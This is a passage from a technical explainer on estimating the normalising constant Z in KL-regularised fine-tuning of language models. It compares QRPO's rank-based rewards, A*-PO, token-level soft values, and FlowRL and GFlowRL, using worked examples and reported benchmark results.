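If $Z(x)$ is known, the right-hand side gives a separate target for each response, and training can minimise the squared difference between the two sides. This target fixes the response's absolute probability, whereas DPO fixes only ratios between probabilities. A policy trained with DPO can therefore fit its comparisons perfectly and still generate responses that appear in none of them.

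### A sum over rewards instead of responses

Responses with the same reward contribute equally to $Z$ in proportion to their reference probability, so they can share one term:

$$Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta} = \sum_{r} P_{\text{ref}}(r)\, e^{r/\beta},$$

where $P_{\text{ref}}(r)$ is the probability that the reference policy writes a response with reward $r$. The student's four two-word replies have rewards of 2, 1 and 0 with probabilities 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35. At $\beta = 1$ this gives $2.96 + 0.68 + 0.35 = 3.99$, the same as the sum over replies. Anyone who knows how the rewards are distributed can therefore compute $Z$ without listing a single response.

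Sampling is a poor way to find out. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, work out the noise for rewards that follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. For large $n$, the standard deviation of $\log \hat Z$ from $n$ samples is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{e^{s^2/\beta^2} - 1}{n}}.$$

With $s = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a learner needs $e^{100}$ samples per prompt to bring this down to 1. Matrenok and colleagues estimate this number at about $10^{40}$, but $e^{100}$ is about $3 \times 10^{43}$.

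The number is so large because $e^{r/\beta}$ grows faster than the probability of a high reward falls, until the reward is ten standard deviations above the mean. Most of $Z$ comes from responses around that level, and the reference policy produces one that good or better about once in $10^{23}$ attempts. Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule, the exponential of the KL divergence, uses a different standard of accuracy and gives $e^{50}$, or $5 \times 10^{21}$, which is also impractically large. These figures assume that real rewards still follow a normal curve that far above the mean, but nobody has observed whether they do.

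### Replacing rewards with ranks

Matrenok and colleagues avoid the problem by changing the reward to one whose distribution they know. Their method, *quantile reward policy optimisation* (QRPO), replaces each reward with a rank:

$$q(y) = \text{the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher than } y.$$

A response has a rank of at most 0.3 if it is in the bottom 30% by reward, and the reference policy writes such a response 30% of the time. The same holds for any other share, so the ranks of the reference policy's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the prompt and the original reward. The sum becomes an integral with a simple solution:

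$$Z = \int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\, du = \beta\left(e^{1/\beta} - 1\right).$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, $Z$ is about 2,203 for every prompt and $\beta \log Z = 0.77$. A response with a rank of 0.95 gets a target log ratio of $(0.95 - 0.77)/0.1 = 1.8$, so its target probability is six times its original probability. A response with a rank of 0.5 gets a target log ratio of −2.7, which corresponds to one fifteenth of its original probability.

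The procedure has three steps:

1. For each prompt, sample some responses from the reference policy and score them with the original reward.
2. Give each training response a rank, the share of those scores that are no higher than its own.
3. Train the policy to minimise the squared difference between $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ and $q - \beta \log Z$.

The first step happens before training. The training responses can come from people, from another model or from the reference policy itself.

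Ranks estimated from few reference samples are coarse. With three samples, the only possible values are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The standard deviation of an estimated rank is $\sqrt{q(1-q)/n}$, which is 0.23 for a true rank of $q = 0.8$ and $n = 3$ samples. At $\beta = 0.1$, an error of 0.23 moves the target log ratio by 2.3. However, the estimated rank is correct on average, and a squared loss fits averages, so errors on different prompts can offset each other. Errors in $\log \hat Z$ do not cancel this way, because that estimate is too low on average.

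In practice, Matrenok and colleagues needed between 1 and 20 reference samples per prompt. One to three were enough when the training responses came from a stronger model. The researchers explain that such responses score in the sparse upper tail of the reference policy's rewards, where extra samples do not necessarily make the ranks more precise. When the reference policy also wrote the training responses, more samples kept improving the results.

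### Results on code and chat

The coding experiment used problems from LeetCode, with the share of tests passed as the reward. Before training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model passed 20.9% of tests on average. The table shows the results after training with each method.

| Method | Information it uses | Average pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | correct solutions only | 18.8% |
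| REBEL | difference between two rewards | 26.1% |
| DPO | which of two rewards is higher | 30.2% |
| QRPO | rank of a single response | 32.7% |

DPO's result varied by 1.4 points between training runs and QRPO's by 1.0, so the gap between them is not much larger than this variation. REBEL used more information than DPO but did worse, so the type of signal cannot explain the whole ranking.

On chat, the advantage depended on the model. Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models with each method and compared the best ones on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares responses with those of a fixed rival and the score is corrected so that longer responses gain no advantage. The Llama model trained on the UltraFeedback data set won 49.8% of its comparisons when trained with QRPO and 39.4% when trained with DPO. A Mistral model trained on the same data won 38.8% with either method.

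### What the ranks leave out

A rank does not measure how much better one response is than another. In an earlier example, one response in 10,000 had reward 1 and all the others had reward 0. At $\beta = 0.05$, the softmax rule with the original rewards picks the good response almost every time. With ranks, the other responses tie at 0.9999 and the good response gets 1, so its probability stays at about 0.01%. Breaking the ties would help only a little, because the exact QRPO solution never multiplies a response's probability by more than about $1/\beta$, or 20 here.

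Matrenok and colleagues describe the exact solution as similar to sampling $1/\beta + 1$ responses from the reference policy and keeping the best, which is eleven responses at $\beta = 0.1$. QRPO therefore computes $Z$ exactly, but for a different objective from the developer's original one. That may be an advantage if the original reward is unreliable at its extremes, since a greatly overrated response gains no more than any other top response.

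A developer can restore a different shape to the reward distribution by applying a function $f$ to the rank, which gives $Z = \int_0^1 e^{f(u)/\beta}\, du$. For instance, a suitable $f$ makes the rewards normally distributed again. But the developer has to supply the shape, which is the information that sampling could not provide. Setting $f(u) = \log u$ gives $Z = \beta/(1+\beta)$ and makes the similarity to keeping the best of several samples exact, although it performed slightly worse in preliminary tests.

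The formula for $Z$ also assumes that ties are rare. Suppose half of the reference policy's programs fail every test on a hard problem, and the rest all have different scores. At $\beta = 0.1$ the true $Z$ is 2,262, only 3% above the formula's value, because low ranks contribute little. If half of the programs instead pass every test on an easy problem, those programs all have rank 1 and $Z$ is 11,028, five times the formula's value. For rewards with fewer than about ten possible values, Matrenok and colleagues recommend estimating the probability of each value by counting.

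With a small $\beta$, training lowers the probability of nearly every response in the data. A response's target is positive only if its rank exceeds $\beta \log Z$. Only the top 23% of the reference policy's responses exceed this threshold at $\beta = 0.1$, and only the top 5% at $\beta = 0.01$. In one data set of comparisons, the preferred responses had an average rank of 0.91 and the rejected ones 0.45. At $\beta = 0.1$, training made the preferred responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely. At 0.01 and below, both became less likely, as often happens with DPO, so the probability moved to responses outside the data. The best chat results came from $\beta = 0.0003$, but at such low values the models improved quickly and later got sharply worse. For general-purpose models, Matrenok and colleagues advise several rounds of training with a larger $\beta$ and fresh responses.

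When learning a reward from demonstrations, the constant $Z$ does not remove the need to know which options the expert considered. If people chose by rank, the log-likelihood of a demonstration would be its rank divided by $\beta$, plus terms that do not depend on the reward, so the learner would look for the reward under which the demonstrations rank highest. But a response's rank is the probability that it scores at least as well as a random response from the reference policy, so the rejected options still affect the likelihood, through the rank instead of $Z$. If the expert never thought of those options, the learner makes the same mistake as before.

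### Working backwards one token at a time

Another way to keep the original reward is to split the large sum into many small ones. Let the *soft value* $W$ of a finished response be its reward. The soft value of an unfinished response $y_{<t}$ follows from those of its one-token extensions:

$$W(y_{<t}) = \beta \log \sum_{v \in V} \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid y_{<t})\, e^{W(y_{<t},\, v)/\beta}.$$

Each sum runs over the vocabulary. If we substitute the formula into itself until only finished responses remain, we get the full sum, so the soft value of an empty response is $\beta \log Z$.

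In the example of the student's replies, the reference policy starts with "Sorry" or "Busy" equally often. It adds "tomorrow" 80% of the time after "Sorry" and 50% of the time after "Busy". At $\beta = 1$, the soft values are as follows.

| Text so far | $e^{W}$ | Soft value $W$ |
|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | $0.8\,e^2 + 0.2\,e^0 = 6.11$ | 1.81 |
| "Busy" | $0.5\,e^1 + 0.5\,e^0 = 1.86$ | 0.62 |
| nothing | $0.5 \times 6.11 + 0.5 \times 1.86 = 3.99$ | 1.38 |

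The optimal policy multiplies each token's reference probability by the value of $e^{W/\beta}$ after the token and divides it by the value before the token. It therefore generates "Sorry" first with probability $0.5 \times 6.11/3.99 = 0.77$, then "tomorrow" with probability $0.8 \times 7.39/6.11 = 0.97$. The probability of the full reply is the product, 0.74, which matches the result from summing over all four replies.

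Given the soft values, generating a reply takes one sum over the vocabulary per token, which a language model already computes. Computing the soft values exactly would mean visiting every branch of the tree of possible responses, so a neural network has to learn them. The network's errors can add up over a response. If it overstates the soft value by 0.01 reward units at every step, the total after 100 tokens is one unit too high. At $\beta = 0.1$, that makes $Z$ too large by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

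A learner with demonstrations can use the same recursion without knowing the reward in advance. A network outputs $Q(y_{<t}, v)$, the estimated value of adding token $v$. The soft value before the token is computed from $Q$ with a sum over the vocabulary, and the probability of a demonstrated token is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{Q/\beta}$. After training, the learner can compute each token's reward as $Q(y_{<t}, v)$ minus the soft value of the text that includes $v$, where a finished response has a soft value of zero. No step requires a sum over whole responses.

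As before, fitting the likelihood alone gives the same policy as supervised fine-tuning, unless the network restricts which rewards it can express. The token rewards of a response add up to $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant for the prompt, which is again DPO's implicit reward. The assumed menu is still every string, because the small sums together cover all of them.

Zeng and colleagues describe work that applied inverse reinforcement learning to fixed demonstration data to exploit the token-by-token structure of text. The method learned both a reward and a policy, and the policy performed well on its tasks while its responses stayed diverse. Zeng and colleagues consider it a strong alternative to supervised fine-tuning, even if the model writes no new responses during training. In later experiments by Fanconi and colleagues, however, a reward that scored every token made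 training unstable.

### Why right-or-wrong rewards need few samples

Eight samples can be enough to estimate $Z$ if the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let $p$ be the share of the reference policy's answers to a prompt that are correct. Then

$$Z = 1 - p + p\, e^{1/\beta},$$

and $p$ is the only unknown. No reward above 1 exists, so there is no long tail of rare, better responses for the sample to miss.

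In *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025) use this kind of estimate in their method, A*-PO. Before training, they sample eight answers per prompt from the reference policy and compute $\beta \log \hat Z$ with $\beta = 1/2$. During training, the policy generates one answer per prompt and is trained to reduce the squared difference described above, whereas standard algorithms need several answers per prompt or a second network that predicts rewards.

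Suppose the reference policy solves a problem a quarter of the time. The true value of $\beta \log Z$ is 0.48. If two of the eight answers are correct, the estimate is exact. If none are, which happens 10% of the time, the estimate is 0. The average estimate is 0.44, slightly too low because the logarithm is concave.

The estimate becomes unreliable on hard problems. If the reference policy solves a problem one time in 20, eight answers will all be wrong 66% of the time, and 50 answers 8% of the time. Brantley and colleagues prove an error bound that requires the success rate to stay above some minimum $p_{\min}$ for every prompt. The part of the bound due to estimating $Z$ is proportional to

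$$\left(\frac{\min\left(e^{1/\beta} - 1,\ 1/p_{\min}\right)^2}{n}\right)^{1/4}.$$

As $\beta$ shrinks, the first term in the minimum grows enormously but the second does not, so this part of the bound stays finite. Halving it takes 16 times as many samples. Brantley and colleagues argue that the condition on $p_{\min}$ is realistic because training rarely teaches a model to solve problems it never solved before. Dropping the problems on which all eight answers were wrong shortened training by 28% and did not reduce accuracy.

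The practical version departs from this theory by estimating $Z$ with $\beta = 1/2$ but training the policy with $\beta = 0.001$. At the smaller $\beta$, the correct value in the example is 0.999 instead of 0.48. Using 0.48 makes the target log ratio for a correct answer about 520. No policy can reach that target for all correct answers, because together they already hold a quarter of the probability and so can become at most four times as likely overall.

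A*-PO still worked well. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with it on competition maths scored 76.2% on MATH500, compared with 74.4% for PPO and 73.2% for GRPO, an algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. Training took 11 hours instead of about 20. With smaller models, A*-PO was about as accurate as GRPO and faster. The estimate of $Z$ must therefore help in some way other than giving the policy its exact target.

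### Fitting $\log Z$ during training

A network can also learn $\log Z$ alongside the policy. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, add a small network that reads the language model's internal representation of the prompt and outputs one number, $\log Z_\phi(x)$. Leaving aside some rescaling, both networks minimise

$$\left(\log Z_\phi(x) + \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\right)^2.$$

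If this loss is zero for every response, then $\pi = \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}/Z_\phi$. The policy's probabilities add to one, so $Z_\phi$ must equal the true $Z$.

A perfect fit on only some of the responses gives no such guarantee. Suppose the training data contain only "Sorry, tomorrow" and "Busy, tomorrow". The loss is zero when $\log Z$ has its correct value of 1.38 and the two replies have probabilities of 0.74 and 0.17. It is also zero when $\log Z$ is 2.38 and the probabilities are 0.27 and 0.06, which leaves 66% of the probability for the two bad replies.

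The rescaling changes what the fitted number means. Zhu and colleagues divide the log-probabilities by response length, because otherwise long responses produce huge updates. If every response has 1,000 tokens, dividing by length gives the same optimal policy as making $\beta$ 1,000 times smaller. If lengths differ, $\beta$ in effect differs between responses to the same prompt, and no single $Z$ normalises them all under the original softmax rule. They also rescale the rewards within each group of eight responses, so the target depends on which other responses the model wrote.

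FlowRL nevertheless beat the standard algorithms in the researchers' tests. Across six maths benchmarks, a model with 7 billion parameters averaged 35.6% with FlowRL, 32.5% with GRPO and 32.0% with PPO. A model with 32 billion parameters averaged 48.4%, 38.3% and 43.3% respectively.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *GFlowRL* that the learned $Z$ had little to do with this success. When they replaced the network's output with a new random number at each step, the 7-billion-parameter model's average score was 36.2%, slightly higher than with the learned $Z$, though scores on individual tests moved by several points in both directions. In FlowRL's training logs, 55 of 421 steps had extremely large gradients, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the untrained network for $Z$.

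Their own method drops the network and averages

$$\frac{r(y)}{\beta} - \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

over the responses that the policy has just written. The expected value of this average is the policy's score on the perturbed utility objective divided by $\beta$, so it stays below $\log Z$ until the policy is optimal.

With this average in place of the network, the model scored 40.9% on the six maths tests. Most of the gain over FlowRL came from another change, a limit on how much a single response can change the policy. Without that limit, the score was 37.0%. The new method also trained two larger models, with 30 and 235 billion parameters, on which FlowRL failed to converge.

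### When the value of $Z$ does not matter

A random number can replace $\log Z$ because of how the policy's gradient works. In the squared loss, $\log Z$ adds the same number $c$ to the error of every response to a prompt, and each response's error multiplies the gradient of its log-probability. Averaged over responses that the current policy writes, the contribution of $c$ is proportional to

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, c\, \nabla \log \pi(y) = c\, \nabla \sum_y \pi(y) = 0,$$

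since the probabilities always add to one. A wrong value of $Z$ therefore makes the updates noisier but does not change their average direction. In FlowRL the cancellation is only approximate, because of the division by length and the reuse of slightly older responses.

For the same reason, A*-PO can work with a value of $Z$ computed for a different $\beta$. A good choice of $c$ reduces the noise, which matters more when a method uses only one answer per prompt. This fits Brantley and colleagues' finding that accuracy improved with the number of reference samples, up to about eight.

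The terms do not cancel if the training responses come from a source other than the policy being trained, as they often do in QRPO. In that case, if $\beta \log Z$ is too low, training raises the probability of mediocre responses as well as good ones. An exact formula is therefore more valuable for a fixed data set than for a policy that learns from its own responses.

They also do not cancel for a learner that is trying to infer the reward, because changing the reward changes $\log Z$. With a random number in place of $\log Z$, nothing would stop the learner from raising the reward of the demonstrations without limit.
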